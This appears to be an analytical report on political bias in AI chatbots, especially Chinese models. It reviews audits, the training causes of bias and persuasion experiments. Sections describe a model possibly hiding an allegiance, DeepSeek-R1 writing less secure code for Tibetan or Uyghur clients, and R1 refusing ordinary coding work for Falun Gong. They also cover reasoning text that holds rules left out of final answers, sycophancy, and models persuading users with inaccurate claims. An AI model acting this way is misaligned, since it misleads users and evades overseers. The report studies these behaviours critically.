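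Multiple-choice tests can also force a model into a position that it would not take in ordinary use. For *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon asked 27 models 2,803 questions, each with four fixed answers ranging from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. Fixed answers are easy to score and let testers cover many subjects. But a user who asks who is responsible for a war normally gets several paragraphs, which may discuss both governments' claims. A model that can only reply with a letter or number has to pick a side.

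Small changes in format can change the results a lot. Salnikov and colleagues first left the country names off the two accounts of each event. When they added the names, GigaChat's preference for the American account over the Chinese one fell from 71 to 14 per cent, and it mostly answered that both were equally correct. An auditor using only one version could therefore have called GigaChat either pro-American or cautious, depending on the version.

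Leading questions cause a similar problem in open-ended tests. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined how often ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cited Russian state-attributed sources on the war in Ukraine, and found them in almost a fifth of answers. The rate was about 11 per cent for neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for questions designed to get pro-Russian material, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. If testers ask one model more leading questions than another, part of the difference between the models' scores will come from the questions.

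Researchers also have to decide how to interpret refusals. Pan and Xu treat them as a sign of censorship, which is reasonable when Chinese models refuse often and American ones almost never do. But their software counted short answers containing "I don't know" as refusals, so a model that had no information about an obscure dissident would look censored. In Lim and Röttger's test, American models refused 15 per cent of requests about Trump's contacts with China before his second term, and Chinese models refused 10 per cent. Political loyalty is an unlikely reason. Some of the models may have been trained only on text from before he won the 2024 election, or may avoid election subjects in general.

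Treating refusals as neutral can hide a model's leaning. Guey and colleagues scored abstentions as 0, and ByteDance's model abstained in 58 per cent of its answers. When they left those answers out, its score moved to −1.70, further towards China than any model's score in their main results.

Translation may explain part of the effect of language. The largest effect in Lim and Röttger's study was on "Chinese foreign influence campaigns", a phrase that suggests secret manipulation in English. Their Chinese version uses *yingxiangli*, an ordinary word for influence that can also mean standing or clout, so a Chinese reader might think of successful diplomacy. Their phrase for Xi's approach to governance, *zhiguo zhi dao*, means roughly "the way of governing a country" and sounds more respectful than the English. The Singapore students' outlines may therefore have differed partly because the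 two students were asking slightly different questions. Guey and colleagues checked their Chinese translations by translating them back, and still found a shift in every model, so translation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Auditors also disagree about what counts as a good answer. When a chatbot said that who provoked the war in Ukraine "depends on one's perspective", Samokhodskyi marked this down as "bothsidesism", because courts and UN investigators have established that Russia was the aggressor. Guey and colleagues would score a similar answer about Taiwan as perfectly neutral. Both choices are defensible for the questions they cover, since the facts about an invasion are easier to establish than the effect of a future defence commitment. A government that quotes either score should explain how it treats neutral answers.

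The model that judges the answers can also have a lean. Lim and Röttger used Gemini as a judge and CEIAS used Claude, both American models. Buyl and colleagues had each model rate its own description of a politician. If a Chinese model treats praise of Xi as normal, it may rate its own flattering description of him as neutral, and the test will miss some of its lean.

Audits go out of date quickly. Seven of Pan and Xu's nine models date from 2023. Guey and colleagues tested much newer ones, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.3, and still found every Chinese model on the Chinese side, which suggests that the Chinese lean has lasted. There is less evidence on Russian models, and it is older, so new versions of GigaChat or Alice could behave differently.

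### Looking for concealed allegiance

Most of the audits above send questions without any information about the person asking, so they could not detect a concealed allegiance in a model that gave slanted answers only to officials who draft sanctions. Samokhodskyi does not claim to have found a motive, and describes the goal of *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* as evaluating accountability and bias, not proving intent.

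CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) comes closer, because its researchers changed the supposed client but kept the task the same. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each of 50 coding tasks five times under each of 121 system prompts. One prompt might say that the code was for a bank, and another that it was for a bank in Tibet. Like CAISI, they ran the downloaded weights.

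The code was vulnerable to attack 19 per cent of the time when no client was named, and 27.2 per cent of the time when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. American officials and analysts cite this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, though nearly three-quarters of the code for Tibet was not vulnerable. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

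CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. The published examples support this view, because a saboteur would presumably want a program that works but has a flaw that is hard to find. In one example, the code R1 wrote for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, the programming language the task required. In another, R1 built a website for Uyghurs with an administrator's page that anyone could open.

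CrowdStrike suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in one narrow way makes it behave badly elsewhere. While learning to follow the Party line, R1 may have come to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad, and then produced worse work whenever those names appeared. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed the effect even more strongly. This is consistent with an association that spreads through ordinary training, but it does not rule out one that was planted deliberately.

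A less political possibility is that R1 writes worse code for any group that its training text associates with conflict or hacking. CrowdStrike's list of clients included the Islamic State, which would have helped test this, but the company did not publish a result for it. The company also did not publish how the Western models performed for Tibetan clients, only how they performed with no client named. If their code got worse for Tibetan clients by as much as R1's did, Chinese political training would be a poor explanation.

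Some of the effect could be chance. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, and a difference of eight percentage points between two groups of that size is only a little over two standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, a few such differences would appear even if the client made no difference. Chance is less likely because several sensitive names had the same effect. Another language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human expert about whether the code was vulnerable on 91 per cent of 85 samples. Another laboratory should repeat the test with newer models.

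R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. It sometimes drafted a detailed plan before ending with a short apology. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so this behaviour must come from the model's training. An open refusal is still a poor example of concealment, because the user knows she did not get the code.

The text that some models write while working towards an answer is another kind of evidence, because it can contain rules that users would not see in the final answer. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, this text described a need to avoid commenting on domestic policies. The final answer omitted this restriction and expressed resolute support for Xi's leadership. CEIAS cites similar work by the China Media Project, which found that Qwen3 produced rules for itself to stress China's achievements but stay neutral about the United States, Kenya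 and Belgium.

This is a limited kind of concealment. The rules match what Chinese regulators openly require, so they are better evidence of enforced positions than of a secret mission. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it answers as it does, since it can include a plausible reason that had little influence on the answer.

Researchers could better test for concealed allegiance by asking a model the same question many times and changing only the invented user, who might be a student, a sanctions official in a third country, or a manager choosing telephone equipment for a ministry. They would then compare the facts and arguments each user received. They would need to test models from several countries, because all chatbots adapt their answers to the person asking, often for harmless reasons. If a Chinese model repeatedly left out the case against Huawei only when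 advising the ministry, and models from elsewhere did not, that would be much stronger evidence than anything these audits have found.

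## Does the lean come from training text or from later training?

A chatbot that praises the Chinese Communist Party could have learned to do so in pretraining, from the many websites that repeat official wording, or in post-training, from a developer who rewarded such answers. A lean from pretraining can arise without any government planning it, and can favour a state that had no part in building the model. For example, an American chatbot can pick up Beijing's phrases because they are common on the Chinese web. A lean from post-training reflects the developer's choices or legal duties, such as complying with China's content rules.

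The cause affects what a government can usefully do. A ban on Chinese models, for example, would not remove Chinese state media from the text that OpenAI trains on. But the two causes overlap. Chinese developers must also screen their pretraining text. Post-training can change a model's politics by accident, for example if raters reward deference to leaders because it sounds polite, so a lean that appears at that stage doesn't prove that anyone ordered it.

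Two papers from May 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, trace the lean to the training text. Bladon and Brinnae Bent, of Duke University, attribute it to post-training.

### Official wording in the training text

Waight's team reported six studies in a Nature paper. They started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers printed on instructions from the central government, and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training set that includes about 189 million Chinese documents.

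Their measure compares documents by the five-word sequences they share. If two documents each contain 100 different sequences and share 20 of them, their similarity is 20/√(100 × 100), or 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. About 3.1 million documents met the threshold, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

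Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the official wording had spread through copying. This helps explain why *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which counted web addresses instead of wording, reported a much lower figure. It found that state outlets supplied only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in another public training set. Counting addresses misses a blog that pastes in an article from Xinhua, the state news agency. Matching by wording catches that blog, but it also counts pages where a critic quotes an official speech at length to mock it.

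State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages than in English. Li and colleagues put their share at 17.8 per cent for Uyghur and 7.8 per cent for Belarusian, though these figures include every government's outlets and some independent public broadcasters. In English the share was about 0.2 per cent in 2025, but outlets under government editorial control supplied 93 per cent of those pages, up from 39 per cent in 2013. The latest jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters had started to block the programs that collect web pages. An independent broadcaster that keeps its articles from AI companies may therefore leave them with a larger proportion of government material.

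OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases from the state-coordinated articles. They chose 1,000 typical twenty-word phrases, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it came close to reproducing the rest. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The team also found that the official phrases were, if anything, harder to predict than the comparison phrases, so the formulaic style of official prose probably does not explain the matches. The models were therefore probably trained on the articles, but this does not show that the articles changed any political answer.

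### Adding state news to Llama 2

To test for such an effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining copies of the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained each copy on one of three sets of Chinese documents: the scripted newspaper articles, other state-controlled news on similar topics from similar dates, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English.

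GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model given no extra text, and judged which were more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text made no difference, each version's answers should have been more favourable about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, they were more favourable almost 80 per cent of the time.

All three sets of documents pushed the model in this direction, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The scripted articles had the strongest effect. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 web pages both answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

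Of the six studies, only this one directly shows training text causing a lean, and it does so for one fairly old model. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Llama 2 was also trained on the official articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, whereas in a commercial model's training data they would be scattered among trillions of other words. The post-training that followed was short, in English and not designed to change the model's politics, so the experiment cannot show whether the lean would survive the far longer post-training of a commercial chatbot.

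### Chinese prompts, English prompts and press freedom

If official text shapes commercial models, the effect should be strongest when users write in Chinese. Several audits already described found such a difference. Waight and colleagues tested it with nine research assistants, who compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one prompted in Chinese and the other in English. The team translated both answers into the same language so that the assistants could not tell which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

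With a language model as the judge, the figure was 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 73 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88 for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap, so building bigger models does not seem to solve the problem.

The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they also tried real ones. Half of the Chinese-language political requests they sampled from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, were for help writing things such as school essays and work documents, and 30 per cent sought information or opinions. They took 822 prompts from WildChat and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers to the Chinese versions.

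These comparisons show that the language of the prompt changes the answer, because the researchers changed the language and kept the question the same. But state media isn't necessarily the reason. People who write in Chinese might write more favorably about China than people who write in English, even if officials had never scripted any articles.

The last study looked for the same pattern in 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than their answers in English. Where the press was freest, the difference was small or slightly reversed. The 37 countries do not include China or Russia, so the result does not depend on the two best-known cases.

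This result is a correlation, and Turkmenistan differs from Norway in much more than press freedom. For instance, its people may write more politely about all leaders. Waight and colleagues checked for this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. The original pattern held when they compared with Spanish instead of English. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, it also appeared in a newer audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries.

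Neither this paper nor Bladon and Bent's seems to have attracted a detailed academic reply so far. One blog post, flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs*, objects that the criteria used for Chinese propaganda apply just as well to American narratives in English. The objection is fair for the main comparisons, which use English answers as the baseline and so cannot detect a slant in English text. Waight and colleagues would probably agree with much of it, since they argue that any large institution can influence models by publishing a lot in consistent wording, and they found signs of this in public health advice about vaccines. They also believe that state media's influence on models has so far been unintended, though governments now have a reason to seek it.

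State media can also affect an answer without any training, because many chatbots search the web before they reply. Li and colleagues gave four models passages from different countries' state media and asked which country owned various disputed territories. The passages shifted the answers towards the claims of the country whose media published them, and the shift was strongest for English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. An auditor who tests a chatbot with search switched on could mistake the influence of a web page for something the model learned in training.

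### Seven models before and after post-training

Developers of open-weight models often release both a base model, which has had only pretraining, and a chat model, which has also had post-training. Bladon and Bent compared such pairs from seven companies, four of them Chinese, two American and one French. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down and kills the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. The model has to choose, with a single letter, which country acted more justifiably. In a separate prompt, it chooses which acted less justifiably. They filled in the names from eight real countries, which makes 28 pairs, and swapped the roles so that no country was always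 the aggressor.

If a model has a real preference, its answer should flip between the two questions, as with the reversed statements in Guey and colleagues' audit. For their main results, Bladon and Bent kept the 31 scenarios in which the answer usually flipped.

They measured the probability that the model assigned to each letter instead of counting its choices. If *p* is the probability of the letter for China and *q* that of the letter for the other country, the score is the log-odds, ln(*p*/*q*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means no preference. They asked each question with the countries in both orders and averaged the scores to cancel any tendency to pick the first option. Suppose a model gives China 70 per cent when China is option A, but only 40 per cent when it is option B. The scores are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Their average is 0.22, so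 most of the apparent preference for China in the first case was a preference for the letter A.

The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which scored −0.15 before post-training and +2.91 afterwards. To turn a score back into odds, one raises *e* (about 2.718) to that power:

- Before post-training, *e*^−0.15 is 0.86, so the odds were 0.86 to 1, equivalent to a 46 per cent chance of choosing China.
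- After post-training, *e*^2.91 is 18.4, so the odds were about 18 to 1, equivalent to a 95 per cent chance.
- The score rose by 2.91 − (−0.15) = 3.06, and *e*^3.06 is about 21, so post-training multiplied the odds by about 21.

The final odds were 18 to 1, but Bladon and Bent's summary incorrectly describes this as an 18-fold shift in the odds. The other Chinese models changed far less.

| Model | Odds of choosing China before post-training | Odds afterwards | Odds multiplied by |
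|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 0.86 | 18.4 | 21 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | 0.23 | 0.90 | 3.9 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | 0.78 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.8 |

Yi moved against China. GLM's starting point is doubtful because its base model behaved unlike the others, and Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some post-training. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, all moved against China, and their odds of choosing it fell by a factor of 2 to 8.

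Six of the seven models therefore moved towards what Bladon and Bent count as their maker's side. That count alone is not statistically significant. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this lopsided would occur 12.5 per cent of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the changes gives a probability of 3.2 per cent, which is more persuasive but still rests on seven models.

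The Western results fit a general bias against China better than loyalty to the maker's country. Mistral's model counts as moving towards its maker's side because it moved away from China, but in English it also disfavoured France, with a score of −1.46. It favoured France only when prompted in French. The three Western models were mildest towards China when its opponent was the United States, and harsher when the opponent was Canada or Indonesia. A model loyal to the United States should do the reverse.

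Qwen's lean is harder to dismiss. It kept the same direction when Bladon and Bent reworded the questions, and more than a third of it remained when they told the model to be neutral. They also tested Qwen with invented countries, and it favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, so the lean does not come only from facts about real countries.

But the odds of 18 to 1 describe the first letter Qwen would write in a test, and people don't usually use a chatbot that way. When Bladon and Bent let it explain its reasoning in a sentence or two first, the score fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country, apparently because it often chose an answer by its position. A user who asked Qwen about a border incident would see a much weaker preference than 18 to 1. The preference might be stronger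 on Taiwan or Tiananmen, but the scenarios didn't cover those subjects.

### Whether the two papers conflict

The findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Waight and colleagues mostly studied how models describe leaders and institutions, and how their Chinese answers differ from their English ones. Bladon and Bent studied which of two countries a model blames for an invented incident, mainly in English. During pretraining, a model could learn to describe the Party in official language, and during post-training it could learn to take China's side in a dispute with Japan.

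Bladon and Bent's own figures show some sign of the effect that Waight and colleagues describe. All seven base models, which had no post-training, were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English. If the direction of each shift were random, all seven would agree only 1.6 per cent of the time. The average increase was small, about 0.32 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. The results for two of the models, GLM's and Mistral's, are unreliable, and Mistral's almost never answered with either letter. The Chinese translations also imitated the style of Xinhua, so the prompts themselves may have led the models to answer in the official voice.

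A base model may also score as neutral because opposing opinions cancel out in the average. It can write like a Party newspaper or like a Tibetan exile, depending on how the prompt begins. If a neutral scenario is equally likely to produce either voice, the average score is zero, even though the model has learned both positions well.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found this kind of behaviour on American political topics by giving unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but completed a sentence about abortion access by calling it a right. The chat version gave a balanced or descriptive answer to both. Post-training made Llama's answers more neutral, the opposite of its effect on Qwen, but left most of the underlying partisan structure in the model.

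Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their test may miss what a base model has learned, so they cannot say whether post-training created the lean or only made an existing one detectable. They also cannot tell whether the lean reflects a deliberate political aim or is a side effect of training a helpful assistant. Their title, *It's the humans, not the data*, therefore claims more than their results support. Post-training uses data too, and some of it may come from other models instead of human raters.

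DeepSeek's models provide better evidence that post-training affects answers on the subjects Beijing cares about most. The company used its V3 model to make R1, so the two share much of their training. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that V3 censored only about 13 per cent of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. The researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the gap, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A much smaller test in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference. On ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese, R1 got none right by the test's standard, while the earlier DeepSeek Chat got five.

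Waight and colleagues also compared R1's answers with GPT-4o's and judged R1's more favourable to China on 99 per cent of their prompts, in both Chinese and English. Training text alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because both companies presumably trained on much of the same Chinese web. DeepSeek's filtering of that text could explain part of it, but the contrast with V3 suggests that later training caused much of it.

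### Experiments that would separate the causes

Researchers could test this without training a new model, because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has published its OLMo 3 models at each stage of training, along with much of the training data. They could ask every version the open questions about leaders and the forced-choice questions about incidents, in both Chinese and English. A lean that came from the training text should already appear in the base model, at least in open-ended answers, while one that came from post-training should first appear at one of the later stages.

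Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the OLMo 3 base model leaned the same way as the later versions on left-right questions, but more weakly. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by less than two to one in the pretraining data and by between four and six to one in the post-training data. This suggests that the pretraining text started the lean and later training strengthened it. The finding is a correlation across eight policy areas, all in English, and does not show that changing the data would change the model's lean.

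Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They called a preference deep if it survived when they placed the same question in different everyday situations, and shallow if it did not. Deep preferences affected 9.8 per cent of questions in the base model and 12.6 per cent after all the later training, while shallow ones rose from 8 to 38.9 per cent. Nobody has shown that national preferences behave the same way. If they do, much of what a single test picks up after later training would depend on how the question is framed.

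By contrast, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a preference for harmless options to one stage of post-training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The preference appeared at that stage in a version of OLMo trained on pairs of chat replies but not in one trained on pairs of reasoning tasks, so the content of the examples evidently mattered more than the training method.

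OLMo's American makers have no duty to uphold core socialist values, so their models cannot show how Chinese rules affect a model. To measure that effect, researchers would need to vary the pretraining text and the post-training separately. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did something similar for cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its survival rate is given instead of its death rate. They trained two base models separately on each model's post-training data, making four combinations. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same post-training data. The result may not apply to geopolitics, because developers rarely set out to teach or remove cognitive biases, while Chinese developers have to teach political positions.

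A geopolitical version would also need four models. The scores below are invented log-odds in China's favour.

| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training under Chinese content rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text without state media | 0 | 1.0 |
| Pretraining text with state media | 0.4 | 2.4 |

In this example, state media alone adds 0.4 and the Chinese rules alone add 1.0. If the two causes worked independently, they would add 1.4 together. The actual score is 2.4, so the remaining 1.0 appears only when post-training builds on something the model had already learned from the text.

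Each of the two papers covers only part of such a table. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 resembles the left-hand column, where they would have seen a rise from 0 to 0.4 and concluded that training text matters. Bladon and Bent's test of Qwen resembles the bottom row, where they would have seen a rise from 0.4 to 2.4 and attributed all of it to post-training, although half of it depends on the state media in the training text.

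Alibaba and its competitors do not publish enough about their post-training for anyone to copy it. Researchers could write their own training examples based on China's published technical requirements, though real annotators may follow stricter rules. To avoid the cost of pretraining new models, they could continue pretraining an existing one, as Waight and colleagues did, but with the state articles mixed evenly into a much larger body of ordinary Chinese text.

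## Do chatbots change their users' political views?

A political slant in a model's answers, whatever its cause, matters to a government mainly if it changes what users think. Chatbots can change political opinions when researchers instruct them to argue for a position, and they change opinions somewhat when they just discuss a subject. Moscow, Beijing and Washington worry that foreign models will change users' views, but no published experiment seems to have tested this by having people discuss a country's disputes with a model from that country.

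### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The largest trials took place in Britain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On average, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no such conversation.

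The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the arguments work.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
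| Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The last row shows that tailoring increased persuasion, but by less than half a point. That gives little support to the Chinese scholars who feared that ChatGPT would fit its propaganda to each social group. The quantity of information mattered much more, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

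Models also made more errors when they gave more information. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A slanted model could presumably persuade people with true facts that all favour one side, and an audit that counted only false statements would miss this.

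Every model in these trials was foreign to the British participants. Alibaba's Qwen is Chinese, and the others are American. So a foreign model can clearly change people's minds. But the researchers chose which side it argued for, and a British model with the same instructions might have been just as persuasive.

A government could make a persuasive chatbot without building a leading model or hiding anything in one. The method in the table's second row raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download Llama, so banning foreign consumer chatbots would not prevent this kind of influence.

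In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), newer AI systems moved British participants about 13 points on policy questions, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

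Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. A conversation raised the share of Americans who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5, but the chatbots had more time to persuade. Of the four models in that comparison, Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive (22 points) and xAI's Grok the least (19). All four are American, so the ranking doesn't show how models from different countries compare.

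*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that chatbots also have sizable effects on political behaviour, measured partly through real petitions.

All these experiments tested what a model can do when instructed, as it would be in an influence campaign or by a provider that hid such instructions in its system prompt. Nobody has found such instructions in DeepSeek or ChatGPT. The complaints in the speeches of Putin and the House chairmen are mostly about a weaker form of bias, in which a model's usual answers happen to lean to one side.

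### When the model only answers questions

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use. They asked 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six models, including DeepSeek V3.1, and did not instruct the models to persuade. A quarter of the participants, the control group, chatted about travel. The rest discussed policy proposals. The 65 proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting rules, energy and chatbot behaviour.

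Afterwards, about 44 per cent of those who had discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average participant's answers changed by 0.94 on American political issues and 1.30 on chatbot policy. These averages include movement in either direction. If one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, the average change is 1, even though overall opinion has stayed the same. The averages cannot be compared with the 9.4 points in the British trials, which measured movement towards one side. Hewitt and colleagues describe the effects as modest compared with those of models instructed to persuade.

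The six models had similar effects. The researchers compared them on each of the 12 topics and found a statistically significant difference on only one, American emissions targets, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across 12 tests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Participants rated DeepSeek's conversations as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5's lower on most counts, but this made little difference to how far their opinions moved.

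The experiment can't establish that a Chinese model influences Americans no more than an American one does. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The topics also gave DeepSeek little opportunity to favor Beijing's positions. China sells solar panels, so it has some commercial interest in American energy policy, but the Communist Party has no official line on ranked-choice voting in the United States. A fair test would need subjects such as Taiwan, on which audits have found a pro-Beijing slant in Chinese models.

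One proposal was that chatbots should present the trade-offs on a topic "from the country in which they were created". Some participants must have discussed this with DeepSeek, which is about the closest the experiment came to the question of whether foreign models carry ideological loyalty.

Opinions also spread out slightly after the conversations, whereas they had moved closer together in the earlier citizens' assemblies on the same proposals. The increase was not clearly larger than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it might come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If so, sycophancy could weaken a model's national lean for users who disagree with it and strengthen it for those who already agree. An American who distrusts Beijing might get a more critical answer from Qwen than one who admires it.

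An American experiment showed that a model's ordinary political lean can affect voters. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) recounts that Potter and colleagues found in 2024 that five exchanges with general-purpose models moved voters by nearly four points. The models had no instructions to favour a candidate, but the conversations were about an election, and most chatbot conversations are not.

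### What people use chatbots for

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025. About 3.9 per cent had political content, broadly defined to include court rulings, immigration forms and complaints to a public agency. Users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document. They stated opinions much less often, and few tried to argue with the model.

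The conversations come from three public collections and do not represent all users. Some people agreed to share their chats in return for free access, and others posted theirs online. The collections also don't cover people who use DeepSeek's own app or Yandex's Alice, and those users may ask about different things.

Persuasion trials exaggerate the influence of a typical conversation because the researchers pick a political topic, pay people to discuss it and require a minimum number of replies. Hackenburg and his co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that people might not choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions outside a survey.

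The lean can still do harm even if few conversations are political. Users asking for information have less reason to be on guard than users having an argument, and a model's choice of facts matters when it provides information. ChatGPT alone had roughly 700 million weekly users by July 2025, so even a small share of conversations is a large number. If a student copies a chatbot's summary of the South China Sea dispute into an essay, her classmates and teacher may read its slant too.

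How people use chatbots also changes with events. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme, though the share of conversations about politics did not rise much. Messages from other countries showed no similar change. A crisis over Taiwan might have the same effect on users in the region, when a model's slant on Taiwan would matter most.

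### One model with two nationalities

If users discount what a foreign chatbot tells them, its political bias should do less harm. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether users do this, with 403 Americans. They told some participants that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant debated either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's initial opinion, for three rounds.

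Participants' average agreement with the chatbot rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale. The nationality label made no detectable difference to this shift. Participants who thought the model was Chinese began with less "human-like trust", meaning that they were less inclined to believe it was honest and cared about them, but they trusted its competence just as much. Only 10 of 1,209 messages were rude about the chatbot or its origin.

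The experiment had no group without a persuader, so it cannot show how much of the 10-point rise came from persuasion. Everyone started on the opposite side of the scale from the chatbot's position, and someone who starts at 0 can only stay there or move towards that position. Some people would have given a more moderate answer the second time anyway. The comparison between the labels avoids this problem because the researchers assigned them at random and both groups used the same scale.

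A study can fail to find a difference even when one exists, so Liu and colleagues used two further methods. One was an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference, in either direction, as large as the smallest one the researchers care about. They set that threshold at 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, and the data ruled out a difference that large (p = 0.037).

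That limit is fairly wide. The average movement of 10.4 points equalled 0.59 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 17.6 points and the limit of 0.28 standard deviations was about 5 points, or about half of the total movement. The test rules out a label effect larger than that, but it could have missed a label that cut persuasion by a quarter, or 2.6 points.

The second method, a Bayes factor, compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor was 12, meaning the results were about 12 times as probable if the label had no effect as if it had one. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should then put the chance of no effect at 12/13, or 92 per cent. For the surveillance topic alone, the factor was only 3.5, which gives 78 per cent. The hypothesis that the label had an effect allows for quite large effects, so a small real effect can produce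 results that favour no effect.

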